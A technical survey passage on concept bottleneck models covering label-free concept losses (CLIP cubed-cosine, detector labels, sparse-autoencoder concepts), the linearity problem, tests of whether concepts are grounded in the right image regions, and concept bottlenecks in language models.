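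Espinosa Zarlenga's experiments show that leakage and useful corrections can coexist, and that L_int can make hybrid models respond to corrections again. Verghese and colleagues have proved that Espinosa Zarlenga's two conditions do not make corrections safe, and their experiments show that a model can perform well once every concept is corrected but still get worse after some of the earlier corrections. They have not yet shown that L_mono prevents harm large enough to matter on real photographs. Nor have they shown that it works when people choose which concepts to check, because they trained and tested with random orders.

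All of these methods also rehearse only true corrections. IntCEM's sharp decline after a few wrong ones suggests that this can make f rely too heavily on a person's corrections. *Learning to Receive Help* leaves the problem to future work and suggests some form of error correction or accounting for the person's uncertainty.

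## What can the loss aim at without concept labels?

The usual concept loss needs a label for every concept in every training image, and most datasets have no such labels. Researchers have used substitutes such as the scores that an image-text model gives to phrases, the output of an object detector, and the internal features of an existing network. Most of these methods start from a pretrained network, called the backbone, and keep it fixed. The backbone turns an image into a vector z of d features. The methods then train a layer that turns these features into k concept scores, and a label predictor f that takes those scores as input.

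### How CLIP scores an image against a phrase

CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, and both output vectors with the same number of entries. Its training raised the cosine of the angle between an image's vector and the vector of its own caption, and lowered the cosine for other images' captions. To score a photograph for "red wing", a program encodes the photograph and the phrase, then computes the cosine of the angle between their vectors. If the photograph's vector were (3, 4) and the phrase's vector (4, 3), the score would be (3 × 4 + 4 × 3)/(5 × 5), or 0.96. A phrase with the vector (−4, 3) would score 0.

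Real scores cover a much narrower range. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) kept a bird concept only if its five best-matching training photographs had an average score of at least 0.26. A score of 0.26 can therefore indicate a good match, and it is not a 26% probability.

Cross-entropy needs a yes or no for each concept, so one approach is to split the scores into two groups. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) does this for chest x-rays, with scores from a version of CLIP trained on medical images. For each concept, a clustering program finds two typical scores and assigns every x-ray to the nearer one. This always labels some x-rays yes and others no, even if all of them show the concept.

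### The cubed-cosine loss

Oikarinen and colleagues avoid the need for a threshold by matching the pattern of CLIP's scores across the whole training set. For concept j, let pⱼ be the list of CLIP scores for all the training images and qⱼ the list of scores from the new concept layer. The program shifts and scales each list to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which gives p̄ⱼ and q̄ⱼ. The loss is

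−Σⱼ (q̄ⱼ³ · p̄ⱼ³) / (‖q̄ⱼ³‖ ‖p̄ⱼ³‖),

where the cube applies to each number in a list separately. Each concept contributes −1 if the two patterns match perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.

Cubing makes the loss depend mostly on the images with the most extreme scores. An image three standard deviations above the mean in both lists adds 3 × 3 = 9 to an ordinary dot product and 27 × 27 = 729 to the cubed one, while an image one standard deviation above the mean in both adds 1 to either. If the scores follow a bell curve, the 5% of images more than two standard deviations from the mean account for 26% of a list's squared length before cubing and 78% after. Cubing suits concepts that most images lack, because small differences among those images are mostly noise. It also preserves the sign, so a very low score still counts against a match, whereas squaring would treat very low and very high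 scores alike.

Oikarinen and colleagues tested the measure on units whose meaning they already knew, the output units of a network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They compared each unit's pattern of activity with CLIP's scores for every class name and picked the best match. Averaged over four sets of test images, the match was correct for 63% of the units with the cubed cosine and 10% with the plain cosine. An earlier measure reached 77%, but it has no usable gradient, so it cannot serve as a loss.

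Using 211 concepts written by GPT-3, a language model, the label-free model identified 74.3% of the birds in CUB, compared with 76.7% for the ordinary network with the same backbone. Crowd workers also looked at the ten highest-scoring images for each of 4,505 ImageNet concepts. They agreed that the concept's name fitted the images in 76% of ratings, compared with 65% for automatically named units of the ordinary network. This test covers only the top of each concept's range, which the cubed loss emphasises, and gives little information about the middling scores that most images receive.

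Because the loss ignores the scale of the scores, it also leaves no natural score for marking a concept as absent. For one ImageNet photograph, the model gave the concept "a hat" a score of 2.70 and predicted "poke bonnet", a type of hat. Setting that score to 0 changed the prediction to the correct label, "strainer". But 0 is the average score over the training images, so for a concept that appears in half of them, a score of 0 would mean that the concept may or may not be present.

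A model trained with this loss can learn only the concepts CLIP already recognises. Oikarinen and colleagues advise using human labels where they exist in specialised fields such as medicine. In 2026, Zhong and colleagues objected that CLIP's usual score describes the whole image, while a phrase such as "curved beak" concerns a detail. Their model learns a query vector for each concept, uses it to weight some patches of the image more than others, and compares the weighted result with the phrase. The contrastive loss described earlier trains these scores using each class's list of concepts as targets instead of CLIP's scores, so all images of a class have the same targets.

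### Labels from an object detector

*VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) keeps the ordinary cross-entropy loss but replaces the human annotator with Grounding DINO, a detector that takes a phrase and draws boxes around matching parts of an image. A language model first lists concepts for each class. The detector then searches each training photograph for the concepts on its class's list, and a concept is labeled 1 if any of its boxes has a confidence above 0.15. Concepts that never produce a box are dropped, which removes ones that aren't visible, such as "loud music". The method also crops some photographs to a single box and labels each crop with only that box's concept.

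Measured against CUB's annotations, the detector found 97% of the concepts that were present, but only 72% of the concepts it reported were correct. The concept loss treats the false detections as true. VLG-CBM's explanations were still easier to read than the label-free model's. Absent concepts, such as "not long, blue-gray wings", made up 23% of the five concepts that contributed most to each bird's classification in the label-free model, compared with 0.6% in VLG-CBM.

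A more serious flaw is that the detector searches each photograph only for the concepts listed for its class. Suppose "yellow belly" is on the list for one warbler but missing from the list for another that also has a yellow belly. Every photograph of the second warbler then gets the label 0 for that concept, and the loss trains the concept layer to give a high score only when the belly is yellow and the bird is the first warbler. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) identifies these class-dependent labels as a source of leakage in VLG-CBM. Searching every photograph for every concept would avoid the problem but require much more computation.

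### Finding concepts first and naming them afterwards

A list written in advance may include concepts that the backbone cannot detect and omit others that it uses. Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, reversed the order with a model called DN-CBM. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds its input from a few active units, on CLIP's image features. For features z, the unit activations h and the reconstruction ẑ are

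h = ReLU(Ez), ẑ = Dh,

where E and D are learned matrices and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of D is a unit's dictionary vector, the direction that the unit adds to the reconstruction. There are many more units than features. The loss is

‖z − ẑ‖² + s Σ h,

where the weight s sets how costly it is to activate a unit. Suppose z is (1, 1) and the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). The first two vectors can rebuild z with activations of 1 and 1, for a penalty of 2s. The third can do it alone with an activation of 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41s. The penalty therefore favours units that match directions in which the features often point, and these directions often turn out to correspond to something a person would recognise.

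The loss never refers to words. To name a unit afterwards, the program compares its dictionary vector with CLIP's text vectors for 20,000 common English words and picks the closest. The name fits only if the vocabulary contains a suitable word. One unit responded to Christmas trees and another to trees in fields, but both got the name "tree". When the team removed "bridge" from the vocabulary, the units for arch bridges and suspension bridges got the names "prague" and "lisbon". In a user study, people found the units more consistent than CLIP's own features, but units whose vectors matched no word well often had no clear meaning.

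The named units can still help correct a classifier. Rao and colleagues trained one on photographs in which every land bird appeared on land and every water bird on water, then tested it on mixed backgrounds. Removing all the concepts unrelated to birds raised accuracy from 82.8% to 89.4%, and from 71.3% to 86.6% for land birds on water.

Papers from 2026 put more effort into naming concepts. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) uses a multimodal language model, which accepts images as well as text, to summarise each unit's highest-scoring images. A language model then filters out concepts that are hard to see or that describe the background. De Santis and colleagues also test whether each name fits. Their program trains an autoencoder on the features of any image classifier, and GPT-4.1 names each unit from ten images that activate it and ten that do not. GPT-4.1 then checks up to 1,000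 images per concept to see whether the named concept is present. A new concept layer learns from these answers with a cross-entropy loss averaged over only the labelled image-concept pairs. The autoencoder thus chooses the concepts, which are then defined by ordinary yes-or-no labels. The program also spreads the checked images across classes, which makes it harder for a concept to stand in for a single class. They report better accuracy than earlier models that use equally few concepts per decision.

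Units can also respond to several unrelated things. Alshami and colleagues took the 15 images that most activated each unit and tested whether the relevant image regions fell into clearly separate visual groups. This happened least often with Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn concepts at several levels of detail at once. But by a second measure, based on a language model's descriptions of the same regions, those models were among the most ambiguous. Both measures partly agreed with human judgements, the visual one more closely.

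### Why random phrases can score as well as real ones

When the backbone is fixed and the concept layer is linear, high accuracy says little about the concepts. Write the concept scores as ĉ = Wz, where W is a matrix with k rows and d columns. A linear label predictor with weights v computes, for one class,

v · ĉ + b = (Wᵀv) · z + b.

Applying a linear label predictor with weights v to the concept scores Wx gives a linear classifier on the original features x, with weights Wᵀv. If there are at least as many concepts as features and W has full rank, Wᵀv can equal any weight vector, so the label predictor can reproduce every linear classifier on the features, regardless of what the concepts are named.

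Consider a model with two features, z₁ and z₂, and two concept scores, ĉ₁ = z₁ + z₂ and ĉ₂ = z₁ − z₂. If the best classifier for a species is 3z₁ + z₂, the label predictor can compute it as 2ĉ₁ + ĉ₂. This is true whether the concepts are named "red wing" and "curved beak" or have names unrelated to birds.

Srivastava and colleagues proved a version of this for concept layers with random, untrained weights. With fewer concepts than features, the average squared error in reproducing a classifier with weights u is at most

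λ_max (1 − k/d) ‖u‖²,

where λ_max is the variance of the features along the direction in which they vary most. The factor 1 − k/d appears because k random directions capture, on average, a share k/d of the squared length of any vector. Half as many concepts as features therefore halve the bound, and with k = d the error is zero.

Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, call this the linearity problem and show it in trained models. On ImageNet100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes, linear models reached more than 85% accuracy with concepts such as "psybxtfoxqxlw" and with words from the Wikipedia article on Roman law. Koh and colleagues' bird models also pass logits to a linear f, but their concept loss trained the whole image network, so the features depended on the concepts.

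The same objection applies to a sparse autoencoder, even though it contains a ReLU. If the reconstruction is good, z is close to Dh, so a classifier u · z is close to (Dᵀu) · h, which a linear f can compute from the units. This helps explain why DN-CBM reached 72.9% accuracy on ImageNet, almost the same as the 73.3% of a linear classifier on the same CLIP features. The concept names cannot have contributed, since shuffling them would not change any prediction.

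To detect an irrelevant concept list before training, Tapli and colleagues propose converting each image's 100 highest concept scores into probabilities and computing their entropy. Low entropy means a few concepts stand out. With SAIL, a newer image-text model, the entropy on ImageNet100 was 3.66 nats for relevant concepts and 4.57 for random strings, close to the maximum of 4.61. With CLIP, the test failed on the CUB birds, where the Roman law terms scored 4.42, lower than the 4.46 for the real bird attributes.

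### Sparse label predictors and a fixed number of concepts

Limiting how many concepts f can use for each class makes it harder to exploit the linearity problem. A random layer generally needs to combine many scores to reproduce a good classifier, whereas a single concept that distinguishes a species can provide much of the information needed to identify it.

Oikarinen and colleagues train f on the task loss plus a penalty known as the elastic net,

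κ [(1 − a) ½ Σ v² + a Σ |v|],

where the sums cover all the weights in f, κ sets the strength of the penalty and a divides it between squares and absolute values. They used a = 0.99, so absolute values dominate. The slope of |v| stays the same however small the weight becomes. A weight therefore stays at exactly zero unless raising it would lower the task loss faster than the penalty grows. The slope of v² fades near zero, so squares alone would leave many small weights.

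They chose κ to leave 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class. This lowered accuracy from 74.1% to 72.0% on ImageNet and barely changed it on CUB. But 30 concepts are still a lot for a person to read, and listing only the few with the largest weights can mislead. When Srivastava and colleagues kept only the five largest weights per class in a label-free CUB model, 49% of its predictions changed.

They therefore propose comparing models at the same number of effective concepts, which is the average number of non-zero weights per class. To reach a chosen number, they train f with gradually weaker penalties, pick the version closest to the target, and remove the smallest weights until it matches. The table gives accuracy with an average of five concepts per class.

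| Dataset and backbone | Random layer | Label-free | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CLIP | 67.6% | 84.1% | 88.6% |
| ImageNet, CLIP | 18.0% | 52.9% | 59.7% |
| CUB, CLIP | 25.4% | 31.4% | 60.4% |
| CUB, network trained on the 200 species | 68.9% | 53.5% | 75.8% |

Without a limit on the number of concepts per class, a random layer comes close to the best possible accuracy on CIFAR-10. When limited to five concepts per class, it falls about 21 points behind VLG-CBM, and the gap is larger on ImageNet.

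The last row shows that the limit is not enough when the backbone has already been trained on the task. A random layer on features trained to separate the 200 species reached 68.9%, well above the label-free model. Such features probably group each species so tightly that five random directions, chosen from 512, are often enough to identify it. The limit also restricts only how many scores f uses, so a single score can still contain too much information about the class. If training on class-dependent labels has made the "yellow belly" score detect one particular warbler, f can recognise that species from this score alone. This could explain part of VLG-CBM's lead.

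The average can also hide differences between individual predictions. De Santis and colleagues extend the measure to count the concepts that contribute to each decision.

### A non-linear layer and a teacher

Tapli and colleagues address the linearity problem in the concept layer itself. They replace the single matrix with two matrices and a ReLU between them,

ĉ = W₂ ReLU(W₁z),

and train this layer to minimise the squared difference between its scores and those of an image-text model, after normalising the latter. The matrices no longer multiply out into one, so f cannot simply undo the concept layer.

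They then train f with help from a teacher, a linear classifier on the backbone's features that uses no concepts. This technique, called distillation, adds to the task loss and the sparsity penalty a term proportional to

T² Σ p ln(p/r),

where p and r are the class probabilities of the teacher and of f, and the sum covers the classes. Both models first divide their raw class scores by a temperature T, which makes the probabilities less extreme. With T = 2, teacher scores of 4, 2 and 0 become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, compared with 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 without the division. The true label would tell f only that the first class is correct. The teacher's probabilities also show that the second class is a more plausible mistake than the third.

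The results on ImageNet100, with a ResNet-50 backbone and concept scores from SAIL, were as follows. The teacher itself reached 91.3%.

| Concept layer | Without teacher | With teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 88.0% | 90.4% |
| Non-linear | 82.3% | 85.6% |

The ReLU lowered accuracy by almost six points, and distillation recovered about three of them. On Places365, a scene dataset, distillation raised the non-linear model's accuracy from 33.6% to 35.4%, still far below the teacher's 47.3%. The paper's headline results are much higher, including 92.5% on CIFAR-100 compared with 65.1% for the label-free model, but they also use a stronger backbone. On ImageNet100, changing only the backbone raised accuracy from 85.6% to 93.6%.

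Replacing the relevant concepts with random strings barely changed the linear model's accuracy but lowered the non-linear model's by about 25 points. High accuracy is therefore some evidence that the concept list suits the task, but only for the non-linear model.

The drop in accuracy is weaker evidence than the paper suggests. With meaningless concepts, the model loses 25 points but still reaches about 60%, while guessing among 100 classes would give 1%. The ReLU also doesn't rule out a bypass in principle. Any number t equals ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t), so a wide enough layer can pass every feature through unchanged. The targets have a similar weakness, since an image-text model's score for a fixed phrase is a linear function of the normalised image vector. With enough different phrases, even nonsensical ones, the scores determine that vector, and f can use it to predict the class. The drop was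 measured on these models, and a different backbone or a longer list of concepts might shrink it.

The experiments give little reason to think that the concepts themselves improve. The non-linear layer still learns from the same kind of automatic scores. If SAIL gives a high score for "red wing" to a bird with a red breast, a more flexible layer will reproduce the mistake more faithfully. Distillation cannot correct the mistake, because the teacher trains only f, after the concept layer has finished learning. It may even encourage f to use leaked information, since f is trained to imitate a classifier that was trained without concepts. Tapli and colleagues acknowledge that distilled models still need testing for leakage. They did not compare the predicted concepts with human labels or measure what happens when a person corrects them, so although the remedy makes the accuracy figure more informative,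 they have not yet shown that it makes the concept predictions more accurate.

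## Can a loss make a concept respond to the right part of an image?

Suppose every bird with red wings in the training photographs also has a black beak, and no other bird has one. The labels don't mark where a property is, so an encoder that responds to the wing and one that responds to the beak have the same concept loss for "red wing". The difference matters only when the model is later given a photograph of a red-winged bird with a yellow beak.

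Real concepts rarely coincide so exactly, but several weaker clues can replace one perfect clue. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, give a bound on how well this can work. Suppose an encoder already predicts some other concepts perfectly, and s of them are clues to "red wing". Each clue is right with a probability of at least 1 − α when it appears, and it appears on at least a share β of the birds. A predictor that uses only these clues, and nothing from the wing itself, can then achieve an error of at most

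α + (1 − β)^s.

If the clues occur independently, the second term is the probability that a bird shows none of them. With ten clues that are each 95% reliable and each appear on 30% of birds, the error is at most 8%. On CUB, a single clue is enough, because the species determines every label.

### Where concept scores get their evidence

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) gave the first evidence that this happens in practice. They drew saliency maps, which show how strongly each pixel affects a score, for models trained on the CUB bird images. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the maps for "leg colour" missed the leg with all three saliency methods. Joint and independent models both had this fault, so the task loss can't be the only cause. However, Margeloiu and colleagues warn that existing saliency methods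 may be poorly suited to concept bottlenecks.

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation*, measured the distance between the most relevant pixel for a concept and the annotated body part. In images 299 pixels wide, the average was about 100 pixels with one saliency method and about a third longer with another. The eye was often among the most relevant features, whatever the concept.

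Covering part of the image tests the same thing without a saliency map. Raman and colleagues blacked out the body part that a concept describes, and then an unrelated part. In an ordinary model trained on CUB, covering the relevant part changed the concept's score by 0.113 on average, and covering the unrelated part changed it by 0.107. For a concept embedding model, the figures were 0.035 and 0.034. The gap was wider on COCO, a set of everyday scenes whose concepts are whole objects such as bowls. There, the ordinary model's scores changed by 0.144 and 0.095.

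A concept can respond to the wrong part of an image even when the concepts are uncorrelated. Raman and colleagues also generated images in which each position holds either a triangle or a square, independently of the others, so no shape helps predict another. Seven-layer encoders predicted every concept correctly, yet an optimiser that could change only the pixels outside a shape's position moved that shape's score by more than 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. Neither a penalty on large weights nor training on such manipulated images brought the change in score below 0.6 without lowering accuracy. The manipulated images are much more extreme than anything a camera would record, but the results show that general-purpose regularisers do not by themselves make a concept respond to the right part of an image.

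Another option is to restrict what each score can depend on. Saralajew and colleagues replaced the usual image network with one that computes each concept score from a single small patch. A classifier's accuracy at predicting species from the concept scores fell from 72% to 43%, close to the 37.5% reached with the annotators' concept values for each photograph. Much of the species information had therefore come from features that span larger areas. But the scores for body, wing and tail concepts still used the head as a proxy, since a patch showing only the head can be enough to identify the species.

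### Two tests of grounding

The energy pointing game measures the share of a concept's evidence that lies inside the annotated region. An attribution method first assigns each pixel a number for its contribution to the concept's score. With A⁺ for the positive contributions, the pointing score is

Σ A⁺ over the region / Σ A⁺ over the whole image.

If the pixels in an image of a bird contribute 10 in total to "red wing" and those on the wing contribute 4, the score is 0.4. If the contributions were spread evenly over the image, the score would equal the fraction of the image that the wing covers, so small parts tend to score low.

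*SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) needs no attribution method. It contains 38,400 realistic generated images of 33 CUB species, each with one attribute swapped, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown. Image generators given such a prompt tend to produce an ordinary blue jay. The team therefore generated two images together, one of the blue jay and one of a bird that naturally has the attribute, and linked the two processes at the start. They discarded the second image and removed failures using an image-and-text model and human checks.

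The test gives two scores. S⁺ is how often a model detects the new attribute, and S⁻ is how often it correctly leaves out the old one. People scored 94.0% on S⁺ and 96.8% on S⁻. The best of ten bottleneck models had an S⁺ of 45.7%. Both scores are necessary because a model that almost never predicts that an attribute is present will still have a high S⁻. One such model, which used a separate network for each concept, had an S⁻ of 100% and an S⁺ of 0.4%. Training an independent model on labels for each image instead of each species raised its S⁻ from 51.6% to 73.6% but lowered its S⁺ from 40.8% to 32.8%.

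In November 2026, Alshami and colleagues applied both tests to six supervised models. This table gives the models' pointing scores on CUB with three attribution methods.

| Model | S⁺ | S⁻ | Grad-CAM | Guided Grad-CAM | Input × gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, soft concepts | 28.3% | 61.2% | 0.28 | 0.65 | 0.22 |
| Concept embedding | 32.6% | 52.3% | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.29 |
| Minimal | 32.9% | 58.9% | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.29 |
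| Autoregressive, hard concepts | 33.9% | 50.2% | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Normal distribution, covariance per image | 33.9% | 52.1% | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.29 |
| Normal distribution, one covariance | 30.7% | 51.1% | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.26 |

All six models detected the new attribute less than half the time. A bias towards predicting "absent" could explain that, but not why S⁺ and S⁻ add up to only 82% to 92%. A model that ignored the image and guessed at random would have a sum of about 100%, however often it predicted "present", while one that recognised the species and predicted its usual attributes would score 0% on both. The sums are what one would expect if the models partly predict the species' usual attributes.

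The concept embedding model did much better in Bader and colleagues' own test, with an S⁺ of 45.7% and an S⁻ of 87.2%. The version they tested matched only 81% of CUB's concept labels, compared with 96% for the one Alshami and colleagues trained. Fitting class-level labels closely may therefore weaken grounding somewhat, though the two versions also differed in other ways.

Models that learn from CLIP instead of human labels start with a similar weakness. Bader and colleagues asked CLIP and related models to pick the right attribute from a group, such as the crown colours. The best model was right 46.8% of the time, compared with 9.3% for guessing and 92.4% for people.

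The pointing scores depend heavily on the attribution method. On CUB, changing the method can more than double a model's score and change the order of the models. The minimal model comes last by Grad-CAM, which uses the coarse features late in the network, and ties for first by input × gradient, which works pixel by pixel. The rank correlation between those two methods is −0.03 on CUB, −0.37 on Pascal-Part (a dataset of objects with labelled parts) and 0.54 on PartImageNet. The scores therefore can't support a ranking of these models, at least on CUB and Pascal-Part.

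The low scores on the part datasets are a more stable finding. Across all models and methods, scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.23 on PartImageNet and from 0.05 to 0.10 on Pascal-Part. They are lower than on CUB partly because the parts are small. Even so, on average, at least three quarters of the evidence for a concept lay outside its region.

### Losses that use no locations

Some losses try to improve grounding without telling the model where anything is. Huang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*, built a model called ProtoCBM, which compares each position in the image with 2,000 learned prototypes and predicts concepts from the best matches. They added three kinds of loss:

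- The cross-layer loss makes positions that look alike in an early layer, which is closer to the pixels, look alike in the last layer too.
- The cross-image loss requires that flipping or rotating the photograph flips or rotates the features in the same way.
- The prediction loss computes the centre of each concept's evidence. It adds the squared distance between the centres of two concepts about the same body part, and subtracts it for concepts about different parts.

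The concept trustworthiness score measures how often a 90 × 90 pixel box around the peak of a concept's map contains the annotated part. With a ResNet-18 network on CUB, an ordinary model scored 22.6%, and the prototypes alone raised this to 44.6%. Adding the cross-layer loss brought it to 51.2%, the prediction loss to 57.6% and the cross-image loss to 62.8%. More than half of the improvement therefore came from the architecture. Species accuracy rose slightly, from 77.2% to 78.6%. The comparison with the ordinary model is uneven, because ProtoCBM produces its own maps while the ordinary model's maps came from a version of Grad-CAM.

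Computing the prediction loss requires knowing which concepts share a body part, but not where that part is. In a model with only wing and tail concepts, this loss would be just as low if the wing concepts responded to the tail and the tail concepts to the wing. Only the concept loss could correct the swap, but with class-level labels it would do little to penalize it.

*Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) also starts from prototypes, and adds a loss that uses those most relevant to each image region to guide how much that region influences each concept.

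Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *SL-CBM*, instead build a map for each concept into the model and combine the maps with a summary of the whole image to predict the concepts. The total loss is

L_Y + λL_C + aL_ent + bL_con,

where a and b are weights. L_C is the absolute difference between the predicted and true concept lists, after a softmax has turned each into proportions that add up to 1. The entropy term L_ent does the same to the concepts' map values at each position and adds up the resulting entropies. If two concepts have equal values at a position, the entropy is 0.69 nats. If their values are 3 and 0, it is 0.19. The term thus pushes each position to support only a few concepts. It doesn't determine which ones, so a patch of tail that supports "curved beak" satisfies it as well as a patch of beak. As printed, the formula also covers the background, where no concept belongs.

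The contrastive term L_con is meant to make concept predictions more alike for images of the same class and less alike for images of different classes. It does not use location. Its weight b was zero in the main experiments, so the published gains of SL-CBM are not evidence for a contrastive loss. When Zhang and colleagues set b to 1, class accuracy and the overlap between maps and annotated regions became less stable.

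The gains depend on the measure. On RIVAL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes with outlined attributes, 44.6% of the area that SL-CBM highlighted for a concept lay inside the outline, compared with 39.3% for CSS, an earlier model based on CLIP. The usual measure divides the area shared by the highlight and the outline by the total area they cover, and on it SL-CBM scored 16.2% and CSS 17.1%. SL-CBM seems to highlight less of the wrong area but also to miss more of the right one. It predicted concepts more accurately than CSS (90.2% compared with 85.7%). On CUB, where the team did not measure overlap, correcting concepts helped SL-CBM and harmed the two models they compared it with. An entropy weight of 5 worked best overall, and much larger weights made the maps too sparse for the model to learn well.

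### Losses that use annotated regions

If the training data include locations, a loss can use them. The form that needs little annotation uses only the outline of the whole object. *Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention* (2026) assigns each CUB attribute to one of 12 body parts, or to the whole bird for attributes such as size, and computes each attribute's score only from the features gathered for its part. One loss draws attention towards the bird, using a bounding box or an estimated foreground, and an entropy term concentrates it. The concept loss also ignores labels that the annotator only guessed, so the model isn't penalised for failing to detect a hidden leg. However, a box around the bird doesn't show which part is the wing and which is the tail.

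EA-CBM, the model in *What Truly Grounds a Concept?*, uses annotated regions for individual concepts, mostly object parts. It computes a value for each concept at every position and averages these values to get the concept's logit. Three losses act on the annotated regions.

The first averages the image features inside the region and trains them to match the filter for their own concept better than the filters for other concepts. In the example of the red wing and the black beak, features from the wing must match "red wing". This loss doesn't stop the same filter from responding elsewhere, so a second one acts on the whole map:

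½ [average inside of ln(1 + e^(−m/τ)) + average outside of ln(1 + e^(m/τ))].

Here m is the map's value at a position, without the concept's constant term, and τ is 0.2. The loss is 0.13 if m is 0.4 throughout the wing and −0.4 everywhere else, and 2.13 if the signs are reversed. Averaging over the part and the background separately gives a tiny beak as much weight as the whole background.

A correct map can still be misleading, because a modern image network mixes information between positions, so the features stored at the wing may describe the head. The third loss therefore tests the input. The training program blurs the annotated region and adds noise, does the same to other regions of similar size in the same photograph, and compares the changes in the logit. Its main term is

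ln(1 + e^(0.25 − d)),

where d is how much further the logit falls when the program disturbs the right region. If disturbing the wing lowers the "red wing" logit by 1.5 and disturbing the tail lowers it by 0.1, d is 1.4 and the term is 0.28. If both lower it by 0.8, the term is 0.83. Two smaller terms reward a fall for the right region and penalise any change for the others. Without them, the model could widen the gap by raising its score whenever the tail is blurred.

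On six datasets with annotated regions, EA-CBM's concept trustworthiness score was 8.6 to 42.2 percentage points higher than that of the best of twelve other models. It also ranked the concepts most accurately, and its classification accuracy was competitive with that of other models trained on concept labels. Annotating every image is expensive, but with concept labels and regions for only 5% of the training images, EA-CBM still beat the best competitor by 3.4 to 29.3 points, and its classification accuracy stayed within 1.6 points of the fully annotated version's.

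This is the strongest evidence so far that a loss can improve grounding, although the measure is close to what the loss optimises. The second loss trains the map to be high inside the region, and the trustworthiness score measures whether the map peaks there. The paper's tests with removed regions are more independent of the loss, and the concepts responded more selectively in those too. Another advantage of EA-CBM is that its logit is the average of its map, so Grad-CAM applied to that layer returns the map's positive part. This leaves less doubt about where the evidence lies.

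The published experiments on SL-CBM and EA-CBM do not include SUB, and ProtoCBM predates it. SUB could reveal a fault that pointing scores and blurring tests both miss. A model might respond only to the wing but recognise the species from the wing's shape and predict that species' usual colour. Its evidence would lie entirely inside the annotated region, and blurring the wing would lower the score as it should. Only a bird whose wing has the usual shape but an unusual colour would show that the score doesn't depend on the colour.

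## How are language models trained with concept bottlenecks?

A language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. A list of concepts is nearly enough to determine a bird's species, but not the next word. Knowing that an article is about sport makes "goal" more likely than "shareholder", but the choice between "the" and "a" depends on grammar and the preceding words. Designers therefore add a residual path alongside the named concepts. Hybrid image models also have one, but a text generator needs it for nearly every word. If the residual path also carries information about the topic, the output layer can predict words without using the "sport" score, and changing that score will have little effect on the text.

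### Classifying text

Sorting texts into a few classes is easier and needs no residual path. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) built such classifiers without human concept labels in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*. ChatGPT wrote 208 to 476 concepts per dataset, with a separate list for each class. A second model turned each text and each concept into a vector, and the dot product of the two vectors was the concept's target score for that text. They trained the concept encoder g with the cubed-cosine loss from the label-free image model, but compared all the concept scores of one text with their targets. They then set negative scores to zero and fitted a sparse linear label predictor f with an elastic net penalty.

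Before training, a correction step sets a concept's target score to 0 unless the score is positive and the concept comes from the list for the text's own class. The table shows accuracy with and without this step.

| Dataset | Uncorrected targets | Corrected targets | Ordinary fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (film reviews) | 90.1% | 94.1% | 94.6% |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 93.1% | 98.1% | 97.8% |
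| AG News (four topics) | 90.1% | 94.5% | 95.1% |
| DBpedia (14 categories) | 98.3% | 99.3% | 99.2% |

The correction closes most of the accuracy gap with the ordinary model, but it does so by making the concept targets depend on the class label, so the higher accuracy is not evidence of better concepts. For example, if "amazing flavors" is on the list for positive reviews, a negative review that praises the food gets a target of 0 for it. VLG-CBM's class-dependent labels have the same fault.

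Crowd workers rated the match between each concept's name and its highest-scoring texts 4.12 out of 5, compared with 2.75 for an earlier approach. When Sun and colleagues switched off the concept "overpriced" in the Yelp model, 2,726 predictions changed from negative to positive. Another language model classified 79% of those reviews as complaining about prices.

### An adversary for the residual path

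For text generation, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. The network turns the text so far into a vector h. One layer computes the concept scores from h, and another computes an unlabelled vector r, the residual path. A final linear layer uses both to compute a logit for every token in the vocabulary. The concepts are the datasets' own labels, so each model has between 2 and 14 of them. For AG News they are world, sport, business and technology.

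The total loss is

L_Y + L_C + L_D + L_E + κR.

L_Y is the cross-entropy for the next token, L_C is the cross-entropy for the text's concept, and κR is an elastic net penalty on the weights from concepts to tokens. The other two terms act on the residual path through an extra linear classifier that exists only during training. The detection loss L_D trains this classifier to recognise the text's concept from r. The entropy loss,

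L_E = Σ p ln p,

where p stands for the classifier's probabilities, trains the residual layer to leave the classifier undecided. If the classifier gives "sport" a probability of 0.97 and the other three topics 0.01 each, L_E is −0.17. If it gives all four 0.25, L_E is −1.39, the lowest possible value. Training therefore removes whatever the classifier uses to recognise the topic, while L_D keeps the classifier looking for new clues.

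To test steering, the team set one concept's score to 100 and the others to 0, generated 100 tokens without a prompt, and checked whether a separate classifier assigned the text to the chosen concept. They also measured perplexity, which shows how predictable the text is to another language model. A perplexity of 12 means that the other model was, on average, as uncertain as if choosing among 12 equally likely tokens.

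| Dataset | Steering success, without → with adversary | Concept accuracy, without → with | Perplexity, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 57% → 82% | 96.8% → 96.4% | 59 → 116 |
| Yelp | 69% → 95% | 98.3% → 98.6% | 12.4 → 13.0 |
| AG News | 52% → 85% | 94.2% → 94.4% | 17.9 → 18.3 |
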